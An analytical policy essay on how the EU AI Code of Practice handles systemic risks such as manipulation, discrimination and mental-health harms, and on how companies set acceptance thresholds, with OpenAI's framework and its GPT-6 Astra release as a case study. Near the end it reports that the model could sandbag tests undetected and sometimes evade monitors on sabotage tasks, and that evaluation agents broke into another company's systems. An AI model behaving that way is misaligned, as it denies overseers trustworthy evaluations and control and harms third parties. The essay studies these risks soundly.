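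In this argument, the model is the trained network alone. The system is everything the user deals with, including the company's standing instructions to the model (the "system prompt"), its memory, its tools and the interface. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an episode that shows why the difference matters. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. If that is right, the network had not changed, and testing it alone would not have revealed the problem.

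But xAI controlled both the network and the chatbot, so it could have tested them together. The objection is more convincing for a company that sells access to its model to thousands of app developers and doesn't know what instructions they give it. Even that company can test the kinds of product it expects its customers to build.

The writers' other requests also fit badly with their argument. If manipulation arises mainly in products, the obvious response is to monitor the products, but they wanted monitoring of deployed systems to be one option among several. They also asked the drafters to drop the requirements to cover system-level scenarios and report near misses. With all these changes, the Code would not have required companies to test for manipulation before release or look for it in products afterwards. The Article 5 ban would have remained, but as Akbulut and colleagues point out,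 it applies only to practices that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

The drafters kept manipulation on the mandatory list. Measure 3.5 of the final Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a signatory with its own AI products to monitor the model as part of those products.

### What persuasion experiments measure

Large experiments since then make it possible to check the claim that nobody can assess manipulation at the model level. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK each talk about one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

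On average across versions of the experiment, persuasive conversations moved agreement by 9.4 points compared with no persuasive conversation. The estimated effect was 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions. In a follow-up with one of the models, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained after a month.

In the same experiment, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. An evaluator can therefore compare how persuasive models are by keeping everything else constant. This is a model-level assessment in the ordinary sense, so the submission was wrong on this point.

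It had better evidence for its point about high-impact capabilities. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training with ten times more computing power would make a model only about 1.6 points more persuasive. They also used a second model to pick the most persuasive replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A regulator worried about persuasion in general would have good reason to look beyond the few most advanced models.

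*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence that product design matters. The study compared AI models with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and the models moved people's views by 4.6 points more. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. Companies can choose the length and speed of their products' replies, so this supports industry's point, but it also shows that evaluators can measure how much such settings matter.

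All of these experiments measure persuasion, much of which may be harmless. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that models persuaded people mostly by supplying many factual claims. Few people would call that manipulation if the claims are true and relevant, but in the most persuasive conditions about 30% of them were inaccurate.

The DeepMind study comes closer to the Code's concept. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Others talked to a model that had a hidden goal but was not told to manipulate them, and the rest read one-sided information cards. In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8%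 when not.

The extra tactics often made no significant difference to whether people changed their minds or acted on the model's advice. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Manipulative tactics are easy to count in transcripts before release, but the count seems to be a poor guide to whether they work. A company would need to measure both the tactics and their effects, since a model that uses manipulative tactics is a cause for concern even when they fail.

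The effects were strongest in finance and weakest in health, and 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries showed significant differences. A single number therefore cannot summarise how manipulative a model is. The April 2025 submission included a request to test models in other languages only if the provider claims to support them. The DeepMind result concerns countries, not languages, but it is a reason not to assume that test results from one place apply elsewhere.

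Some cheaper tests use no human participants. In one benchmark that Vanschoren mentions, an AI model tries to persuade another to transfer money. The result may reflect how easily the second model is persuaded as much as how dangerous the first one is.

### From changed opinions to a changed election

A shift of 10 points on a 100-point scale does not mean that 10% of people changed sides on a policy, and people who do change sides may not change their vote. Opinions may also be a poor guide to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 14,779 people in the UK, in which models tried to persuade them to sign real petitions. Conversations with the models raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

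The models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first study and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Still, supplying information was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of the eight for producing signatures. A company that measures only changes in opinion could misjudge which model is more dangerous.

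The larger gap is that these experiments don't measure exposure in ordinary use, because participants were paid to have a political conversation. To find out what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes, Velez and colleagues built one, recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, and let them get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that secretly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

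Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group received a single open attempt at persuasion at the end, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month changed by an estimated 1 percentage point in the first group and 21 in the second.

The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. By the end, 60% had seen a mention. If the chatbot had no effect on the other 40%, the effect on those exposed was about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Low exposure therefore explains only part of the difference, and much of the rest is probably because the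 hidden arguments were short.

This is the best available evidence about ordinary use, and it is somewhat reassuring. But the 95% interval for the 1-point change runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, and a 3.7-point shift would decide many close elections. The experiment also tested only one fairly obscure policy and one cautious way of raising it. A company or government that didn't mind being caught could be much more direct.

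To estimate the effect on an election from these numbers, an assessor also needs data on how many voters actually discuss the election with a chatbot, which persuasion experiments cannot supply. Suppose that a country has 40 million voters, that 5% of them discuss the election with a chatbot that favours one of two candidates, and that 10% of those people switch to that candidate. Those 200,000 switched votes are 0.5% of the total and change the gap between the candidates by 1 percentage point. If only 0.5% of voters have such a conversation, the gap changes by 0.1 percentage points. Experiments can help estimate the share who switch, but neither experiments nor usage data account for rival campaigns that use chatbots of their own.

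The submission was therefore right that testing the model can't establish harm to an election. But testing it on a cyber range can't establish harm to a hospital either, and the submission contains no request to remove cyber offence from the list. The two risks differ only in degree, which seems a better reason to add evidence from real use than to drop manipulation.

### Discrimination in a test and in the world

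Bias is easier to test for than manipulation, at least in its simplest form. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington isolated the effect of a name by changing only the names on more than 500 CVs. They used names typical of white or Black Americans, and of men or women. Three language models then ranked the CVs against job descriptions in nine occupations. White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests, and female-associated names in only 11.1%.

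The 85.1% is a share of statistical tests, so it doesn't mean that 85.1% of Black applicants were worse off. A test counts as favouring white names whether the gap is large or barely detectable. The harm to applicants depends on what the employer does with the ranking. A small gap leads to rejections if the employer interviews only the top five candidates, but may not if the employer reads every CV.

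The test also covers only part of what the law prohibits. EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, where someone is treated worse because of a characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin, from indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A model could ignore names and still mark down every CV with a two-year gap, which would affect more women than men. Whether that is unlawful may depend on the job, and the company that trained the model doesn't know what the job is.

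Scale is even harder to detect by testing one model. Hacker and colleagues describe how biased output from a leading model can spread through hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time, because many products depend on it. Suppose ten employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular applicant. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is about 6 in a million. If all ten rely on the same model and it gives the same verdict each time, the chance is 30%. Each decision is equally biased in both cases, but in the second the applicant may be unable to find any job. An assessor would need to know how many employers use the model, and few companies publish that. Hugging Face wanted research on the related problem of how biases from several uses of one model can add up for the same group.

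The three models in the CV study were fairly small and open, which fits the drafters' view that discrimination isn't specific to the most advanced models. The drafters can't have taken discrimination off the short list for lack of tests, since Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 AI safety datasets that includes tests of social bias.

### Distress and reliance in conversations

For public mental health, the most useful published figures come from a developer. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, how many of its weekly users showed certain signs of distress or reliance. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so small percentages correspond to large numbers of people:

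| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The first two rows measure exposure, because they count people who were in distress while they used ChatGPT. Many of them would have been in distress anyway. About 5% of American adults report in the US government's annual survey on drug use and health that they seriously considered suicide in the past year, and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it. A smaller problem is that the categories may overlap, so the same person could appear in more than one row. For both reasons, it would be wrong to conclude that ChatGPT harms 3 million people a week.

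The chatbot may have made things worse for some of these people, helped others and made no difference to the rest. A count of conversations can't separate these groups. The third row is closer to a harm the chatbot itself could cause, but attachment isn't always harmful, and a person may become attached to a chatbot because they were already lonely.

Detection errors matter a lot for anything this rare. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 shows a sign, and the company's software catches 90% of these users but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. Among a million users, it will flag about 900 correctly and 999 wrongly. More than half of the flags will be wrong, even though the software classifies about 99.9% of users correctly. OpenAI warned that, for this reason, small differences in method could change its figures significantly.

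The figures still show that the exposed group is large enough to justify serious study, and if the company keeps its definitions constant, they can show whether the group is growing. OpenAI also tested how its models respond to such users. In automated tests on difficult conversations about suicide, an updated GPT-5 gave the kind of answer the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. A company can run this test before release, but the test only measures whether the model follows the company's idea of good advice. Someone else has to study whether the advice helps users.

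### Methods that partly work

No single method can show how much harm a model causes in use, but several can provide partial evidence. The Code already mentions most of them. Measure 3.1 refers to surveys and community consultations, and Measure 3.5 refers to user feedback, incident forms and privacy-preserving analysis of model inputs and outputs.

| Method | What it can show | Who holds the data | Main weakness |
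|---|---|---|---|
| Usage data | How many people use a model in a risky way, and how often | The provider, or the company that runs the app | No information about the user's life outside the chat |
| Incident reports | That a serious harm has happened, and sometimes how | Providers, authorities, hospitals and courts | Nobody knows how many cases go unreported |
| Panel surveys | How the same people change over months or years | Universities and statistical offices | Small effects require huge samples |
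| Staged release | Whether a new model or feature changes outcomes | The provider | Works only with a comparable group that has to wait |
| Comparison with non-users | Whether users do worse than similar people | Survey researchers and health services | Users differ from non-users in other ways |

Surveys can need very large samples to detect a small increase in harm. Suppose a chatbot raises the share of users who develop a serious problem from 1% to 1.1%. Among 50 million users, that is 50,000 extra people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a survey would need about 163,000 users and as many comparable non-users. A survey of 5,000 people that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that a widely used chatbot is safe.

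Comparisons with non-users can't show on their own whether an app caused harm. If heavy users of a companion app are lonelier than other people, the app may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have chosen the app. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by questioning people before they start using the app and following them afterwards, but they can't eliminate it.

Staged release could provide better evidence, because the company decides who gets a new feature first. If it chooses at random, any later difference between users with and without the feature is probably due to the feature. The Code lists gradual access as an example of a safety measure, but a company that starts with its most enthusiastic customers will learn little about what the feature causes. Velez and colleagues randomly assigned thousands of people to different chatbots for two months and measured their views on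 basic income. The same design could measure loneliness or sleep.

Researchers can't ethically cause participants real harm in such experiments, so Akbulut and colleagues used invented investment funds and food supplements. A company can partly avoid this problem by testing a protection instead of a danger. For example, it could show reminders to take a break to randomly chosen users and check whether they do better than the others.

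Different organisations also hold the necessary data. A provider can see that someone talked to its chatbot for four hours a night but not that the person later went to hospital, and the hospital has no record of the chatbot use. If another company runs the app, the provider may not even know the hours. Linking these records would require a legal basis under data protection law and a good deal of trust. The Code requires signatories to give some independent evaluators free access to their models, which helps with testing, but it doesn't require them to share conversation records or usage data. Outside researchers therefore depend on what companies choose to publish, as they did with OpenAI's figures.

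### Sorting the Code's examples

The twelve examples in Appendix 1.1 vary greatly in how measurable they are. They are sorted below by where the most useful evidence comes from, and some placements are debatable.

| Example in the Code | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Testable before release | An evaluator can try to extract personal data that the model has memorised |
| Illegal, hateful or false content | Testable before release | An evaluator can ask for it and count how often the model complies |
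| Non-discrimination | Testable before release, in part | Paired tests show unequal treatment, but not whether a real decision was unlawful |
| Public mental health | Observable only after release | The harm develops over time and depends on the user and the product |
| Major accidents | Observable only after release | The danger depends on where companies install the model and what checks they keep |
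| Critical sectors and infrastructure | Observable only after release | Operators can count outages, but only once they rely on the model (attacks belong under cyber offence) |
| Economic security | Observable only after release | Statistics on jobs and wages exist, but it is hard to isolate the effect of one model |
| The environment | Observable only after release, for the most part | A company knows how much electricity training used, but later use depends on demand |
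| Freedom of expression | No agreed indicator | It is easy to count refusals, but people disagree about which ones are wrong |
| Democratic processes | No agreed indicator | Turnout, trust and polarisation can move in different directions, and people disagree about which matters most |
| Concentration of power | No agreed indicator | Market share captures some economic power, but not political or military power |
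| Non-human welfare | No agreed indicator | People disagree about which beings count and how to compare their interests |

Brundage and Ball wanted to include only risks that a developer can observe before release. That criterion would have allowed at most the first group. It would have excluded public mental health, even though the harm can be as serious as death and a company can collect good evidence about it once people use the product.

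An entry outside the first group can still include a narrower harm that can be tested for before release. For example, the entry on democratic processes could include giving wrong voting dates, and the one on public mental health could include responding badly to someone who mentions suicide.

Harmful manipulation doesn't fit into any one group. Evaluators can test how persuasive a model is before release, but they can't observe how many people it reaches until after release. They still have no agreed way to decide when persuasion becomes manipulation.

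## Deciding whether a measured risk is acceptable

Once a company has identified a systemic risk and gathered evidence about it, it must decide whether to go ahead with the model. Measures 3.3 to 4.2 of the Code set out the steps, from modelling how the harm would occur to making the final decision. The Code relaxes its requirements at several of these steps and doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

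### From a pathway to a probability

Measure 3.3 requires "systemic risk modelling", which means working out the pathways through which a risk might materialise. The company has to build on its scenarios and use methods that are at least state-of-the-art. For the criminal group that attacks hospitals, a simple model could multiply three numbers, all of them invented here:

- Two groups a year try an attack of this kind with the model's help.
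- Each has a 5% to 50% chance of getting a working exploit.
- A group with a working exploit has a 1% chance of shutting down hospitals across a whole country.

This gives a yearly probability of between 0.1% and 1%. Suppose that the damage would be between €1 billion and €10 billion.

Results from a cyber range help estimate only the second number. The company would need police or intelligence reports for the first and people who know hospital security for the third. The calculation is still useful because it shows where the uncertainty comes from. In this case, the whole tenfold range in the probability comes from the second step, so more testing of the model would help. The marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds, also depends on how often such groups would succeed without it. If they got a working exploit in 5% of attempts without the model, the bottom of the range would represent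 no added risk.

Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of probability and severity. Samwald and colleagues accept a quantitative estimate, a qualitative one or something in between, given as a risk score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format. Their examples range from a single word such as "critical" to a matrix with percentages and euros. The Code's requirements first become less strict here, and they do so for all risks, including the four specified ones, so a company that has worked out the numbers above could still report only "moderate".

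### What "moderate" hides

Multiplying probability by damage gives the expected loss per year:

| Yearly probability | Damage of €1 billion | Damage of €10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €1 million | €10 million |
| 1% | €10 million | €100 million |

The highest expected loss is 100 times the lowest, and "moderate" could describe any figure in that range. Even the middle of the range depends on how it is calculated. Averaging the two ends of each input range gives 0.55% and €5.5 billion, for an expected loss of about €30 million. Using the geometric mean, which is the same multiple away from both ends, gives about 0.32% and €3.2 billion, for an expected loss of €10 million.

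The label also does not specify a time period. A yearly probability of 1% becomes 9.6% over ten years if nothing changes. Similarly, if ten companies each release a model with an independent 1% yearly risk, the chance of at least one such attack in a year is 9.6%, although each company may have called its own risk moderate.

A risk matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose a company calls a probability of 0.1% to 1% "unlikely", a probability of 1% to 10% "possible", and damage of €1 billion to €10 billion "high". A risk with a 0.9% probability and €9 billion in damage is "unlikely" and "high", and its expected loss is €81 million. A risk with a 1.1% probability and €1.1 billion in damage is "possible" and "high", so it ranks above the first, but its expected loss is only about €12 million.

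Numbers can make a guess look like a measurement. For loss of control, any yearly probability would mostly reflect the assumptions of whoever produced it, and a careful description in words may be more honest. But a company that uses words can still define them. For instance, it could write that "moderate" means an expected loss of €1 million to €100 million a year. The Code doesn't require such definitions, although the Model Report must justify the estimates and compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the model at its full capability.

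### Tiers and other criteria

Measure 4.1 requires a company to define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and the company may add risk estimates to the definition. It therefore doesn't have to compare its estimate directly with anything. It could estimate an expected loss of €100 million and then base its decision mainly on whether the model can complete certain hacking tasks. It must take the estimate into account, but the Code doesn't specify how. Relying on capabilities has a practical advantage, because an evaluator can check them before release, while nobody can check a yearly probability of 1%.

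The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. These requirements give the AI Office something fairly definite to check.

However, the Code doesn't require any tier at which the company must stop. An earlier version apparently came closer, by requiring at least one tier at which the risk "is considered to be unacceptable". *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) quotes this requirement, but it is not in the final Code. The requirement refers to "selected" risks, which suggests that it comes from the March 2025 draft. Under the final wording, a company whose model reaches the top tier can satisfy this part of the measure by adding a higher tier.

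The second relaxation lets the company define "other appropriate" acceptance criteria for a risk outside the four if tiers are "not suitable" for it. A tier has to be both measurable and based on capabilities, and some of these risks probably fail only the second condition, so it would be unfair for critics to read the exception as an admission that nobody can measure them. For emotional reliance, for example, a company could release a new model to randomly chosen users and halt the release if the share who talk to it for more than three hours a day rises by a tenth compared with everyone else. That criterion is measurable, but it is based on what users do rather than on what the model can do. The draft wording that Kyrychenko and colleagues quote would have allowed tiers based on harmful outcomes or expected harm, so the exception is necessary partly because the final Code defines tiers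 more narrowly.

The exception is weak because criteria other than tiers don't have to be measurable. A company could decide that a risk to democratic processes is acceptable if its policy team thinks so after talking to outside experts. This may be the best anyone can do for a harm with no agreed indicator, but then the exception does amount to an admission that the harm can't be measured. The exception also depends on which list a risk is on, regardless of whether anyone can measure it. A company may use other criteria for discrimination but not for harmful manipulation, even though bias is easier to test for than manipulation.

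Measure 7.2 partly makes up for this by requiring the company to set out, in its Model Report, the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risks would no longer hold. This requirement applies to every systemic risk, whatever criteria the company used. If the company cannot name any observation that would change its mind, it hasn't really set a criterion, and the AI Office could object on that basis.

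### The safety margin and the decision

The Code requires the company to allow an "appropriate" safety margin when it applies its criteria, but doesn't specify a size. The margin must account for uncertainty about the sources of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. For example, the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have understated what it can do, or people may get around the safeguards.

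A company could base its margin for error on how much its past tests underestimated its models. Suppose a tier begins at a 50% success rate on a set of hacking tasks, and later testing raised the scores of the company's last five models by 4, 6, 8, 11 and 15 percentage points. The company could use the largest error as its margin and treat any new model that scores 35% or more as having reached the tier. Five models is a small sample, so the next error could be larger, but the AI Office could at least see how the company chose the margin.

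Suppose the company in the hospital example accepts an expected loss of up to €15 million a year. The €10 million estimate would pass, but a cautious company would use the top of the range, €100 million, which fails. It then adds safeguards that it believes will block 95% of the harm, which would reduce the expected loss to €5 million. If they block only 80%, the loss is €20 million and the model fails again. A fairly small error about the safeguards has made the remaining risk four times as large. A company probably needs the widest margin when it depends on safeguards to get below its limit.

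Under Measure 4.2, a company may develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, so it may have to stop work on a model it has not yet released. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the company must add safeguards and repeat the cycle. Where necessary, it must also withhold, restrict or withdraw the model. A negative decision is therefore usually temporary. The company makes the decision itself, using limits it chose.

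### OpenAI's framework

The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, shows how one company fills in these blanks. It is the public summary of OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework under the Code, and it also serves as the company's framework under California's frontier AI law. OpenAI's approach is still based on its older internal rules, the Preparedness Framework.

It would be easy to summarise OpenAI's definition of systemic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The actual definition is broader. It includes "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", and the two figures follow the word "including", so they are one example of what counts. OpenAI also states that it uses "systemic" to cover systemic risks under the AI Act. In practice, though, the framework currently addresses only four categories, and these are the Code's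 four specified risks:

| Risk | Highest published tier | Probability and severity | Status of the tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out a new kind of attack when given only a goal | Estimated | In use |
| CBRN weapons | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat without human help | Estimated | In use, mainly for biological and chemical threats |
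| Loss of control | The model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion | Estimated | Exploratory, except for self-improvement |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Not yet estimated | Exploratory |

The last row falls short of the Code, which requires an estimate for every identified risk (Measure 3.4) and doesn't let companies use "other" criteria for a specified risk. OpenAI writes that it is still in the early stages of developing an approach, and that measures such as monitoring after release are the best response to many of these risks. This is reasonable for influence operations, because their reach matters so much, but persuasion experiments show that companies can do some testing before release. The AI Office receives the full framework, which may contain more than the public summary.

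The CBRN tiers have the clearest basis for comparison. For the middle tier, OpenAI asks whether the model gives "meaningful" help to someone with basic technical training, compared with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline avoids the problem of successive small increases, because OpenAI compares each new model with the 2021 tools rather than with the previous model. But the framework doesn't quantify "meaningful". OpenAI also explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so the nuclear part of this mandatory risk has no real tiers.

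The tiers for loss of control leave more room for disagreement. The middle tier is for models that can "reliably" evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, and that it could "sometimes" evade the company's monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks. Assessors might disagree about whether this counts as reliable evasion.

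### How OpenAI decided to release GPT-6 Astra

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how a developer decides whether a measured risk is acceptable. While still testing the model, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. In its newer framework, OpenAI gives this kind of caution as an example of a safety margin, noting that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

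OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence the company gathered next. The model scored 100% on a public test of exploit writing. Because Astra might have seen the flaws in that test during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones, during which the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke into a protected browser and took full control of an operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it released the model two days later.

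Reaching the top level led to more safeguards but did not rule out release. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must "sufficiently" minimise the risks of a Critical model both during development and before deployment. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections. It had also paused some training for two weeks after agents in a cyber evaluation broke into another company's systems, and it held back certain larger training runs for longer.

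The public evidence that the remaining risk was small enough is harder to assess. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would still have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI has other protections, such as software that detects abuse and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, so the actual chance should be lower. But neither announcement estimates how likely the remaining harm is or how much damage it could do. The decision depends on how OpenAI interprets the word "sufficiently", and readers can't tell how close the company came to judging the risk unacceptable.

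Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor, even though OpenAI found it better behaved overall. OpenAI relied on monitoring as one layer of its safeguards, so the Code's safety margin should cover this kind of uncertainty about them.

The release raises another problem with the tiers. The Critical threshold is worded almost exactly like the top cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework. If Astra has reached that tier, the published framework has no cyber tier left above the model, although Measure 4.1 requires at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI may already be addressing this. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

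Everyone with a formal role in these decisions belongs to OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. For the EU, the board of OpenAI Ireland oversees systemic risk. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) calls for rules that are "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based". The company's own tiers are risk-based mainly in that safeguards increase with capability, and that increase doesn't depend on a public estimate of how likely the harm is.

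### Thresholds in deaths and money

A threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, similar to the one in California's law, works well for attacks and accidents. Officials can count the dead and insurers can add up the damage afterwards, so two assessors would usually agree on whether an incident had crossed it. The dollar figure is a tenth of the $10 billion that Brundage and Ball suggested for adding a new risk to the Code's list. But the threshold covers only severity, so the company still has to judge how likely a harm must be before it is "material".

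The words "single incident" can exclude harm that is spread over many separate events. If 200 people a year died after becoming dependent on a chatbot, each in separate circumstances, no incident would come near 50 deaths, but one attack that killed 51 people would exceed the threshold. A biased hiring model that cost a million applicants €2,000 each would cause €2 billion in losses, spread over a million decisions. Someone could argue that the model's release was the single incident, which would put the same losses above the threshold. Other harms, such as an unfair election or the surveillance of a whole population, don't fit a threshold measured in deaths or money.

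Because the definition only "includes" these figures, OpenAI could still treat such harms as severe. Its framework mentions damage to democratic processes when it covers manipulation, but doesn't discuss discrimination, public mental health or the environment. An outside reader can't tell whether OpenAI considered these harms and decided they were not systemic, or never examined them closely. The Model Report has to describe how the company identified its risks, so the AI Office should know more.

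A company that wanted to cover gradual harms could set a threshold per year instead of per incident, such as 50 additional deaths a year among users in the EU. This would include the chatbot deaths, but the company would have to show how many of them the model had caused. The single-incident rule avoids much of that difficulty, which may be part of its appeal.

### Adding up different risks

Measure 4.1 also requires the company to decide whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable. The Code doesn't define the phrase or explain how to combine the separate risks. The total matters because a model just below the limit on four risks could be more dangerous than a model just below it on only one. But the risks are hard to combine because they have no common unit.

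Money is the obvious candidate for a common unit. A company could easily add the expected loss from cyberattacks to the expected loss from accidents. To include deaths, it would have to put a price on them. OpenAI's two figures would imply $20 million per death if they marked equally bad outcomes, though OpenAI doesn't claim that they do. Putting a price on harm to freedom of expression or democratic processes would be a political judgement that a company has no particular authority to make.

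Scoring risks avoids the need to put a price on them but causes other problems. If a company averages its scores, a model with scores of 8 and 2 gets a 5. Adding a third risk with a score of 2 lowers the average to 4, although the model now poses more risk. If the company uses only the worst score, a model with one risk at the limit gets the same score as a model with ten.

The risks may also depend on each other. Suppose each of the four specified risks has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 3.9%. If the same failure would trigger all four, the chance is 1%, but all four disasters would happen together. OpenAI's precautions for Astra show how two of the risks overlap. They cover both criminals using the model to attack systems and the model itself attacking systems without authorisation. The second case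 is both cyber offence and loss of control, so adding the two risks could count it twice. Assessing them separately could miss that hacking skill makes a loss of control more dangerous.

OpenAI's framework calls for a review of the tiers for each category but gives no method for combining them. That is understandable, and a single total would probably be misleading. A company could still write scenarios in which two risks occur together, and require stronger safeguards when several risks are close to their limits. It could then explain in words why it considers the combination acceptable, which Measure 4.1 already requires it to justify.

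### Whether the Code gives enough guidance

Kyrychenko and colleagues, who analysed more than 40 regulatory documents, argue that the Code gives companies detailed requirements but too little help in turning them into working risk management. They say the rules specify what to measure but offer "no concrete methodology" for measuring it, so each company has to develop its own approach.

Some of their evidence is weak. They quote wording that is not in the final Code, and they describe its "trigger points" for extra testing as thresholds of computing power, although a company may also base them on time, development stage or user access. But their main complaint holds for the final text, which has no method for converting a test score into a probability, no size for the safety margin and no way to combine risks. The requirement to use "state-of-the-art" methods doesn't help much, because the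 Code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, and companies have no established practice for many social harms.

The Code recognises that finding the most effective methods is "an evolving challenge", and a formula from July 2025 might already be out of date. This justifies not prescribing a method, but is a weaker excuse for leaving the terms so loose. The Code could have required every estimate to state the period it covers and what its labels mean, since those requirements would not go out of date.

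Outside organisations have supplied some of the missing guidance. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a template for a Safety and Security Framework with example language and blanks, including a section on deciding whether risks are acceptable. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code. In a later version, it marked which parts come from the Code and explained how it interprets what a framework must describe. If several companies used the template, the AI Office could compare their documents more easily, but each company would still have to choose its own limits.

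Another option is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is under control. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Ideally, this documentation would meet the standard of a safety case, but the paper calls that an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it will be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. A safety case for the hospital scenario would state, for example, that the safeguards block 95% of the harm, and give the evidence. A reviewer who thought the true figure was 80% could then challenge that step, even if nobody could defend a single number for the whole risk.

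## How companies respond to open-ended duties

A company that sets its own limits and safety margin still has to guess how much work will satisfy the AI Office. Economists and sociologists studied this kind of guessing long before the AI Act, mostly in accident law, antitrust and employment law. Economists examined how much effort a vague rule produces, and sociologists what kind of effort.

### How much effort a vague rule produces

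Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, analysed a profit-maximising company that doesn't know exactly where a court will draw the line between legal and illegal conduct. They found that this uncertainty gives the company less reason to be careful, because it may get away with a violation. But extra care also lowers the chance that the court will hold it liable, so the company may be more careful than the law intends. Later work usually credits this result to Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*.

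Their formula shows which effect is stronger. Let L be the expected cost that the company's conduct imposes on other people, and F the chance that a court holds the company liable. Suppose that a liable company pays the whole cost, and that the company is now at the level of risk that is best for society. Its gain from creating one more unit of risk is then:

(1 − F) × L′ − F′ × L

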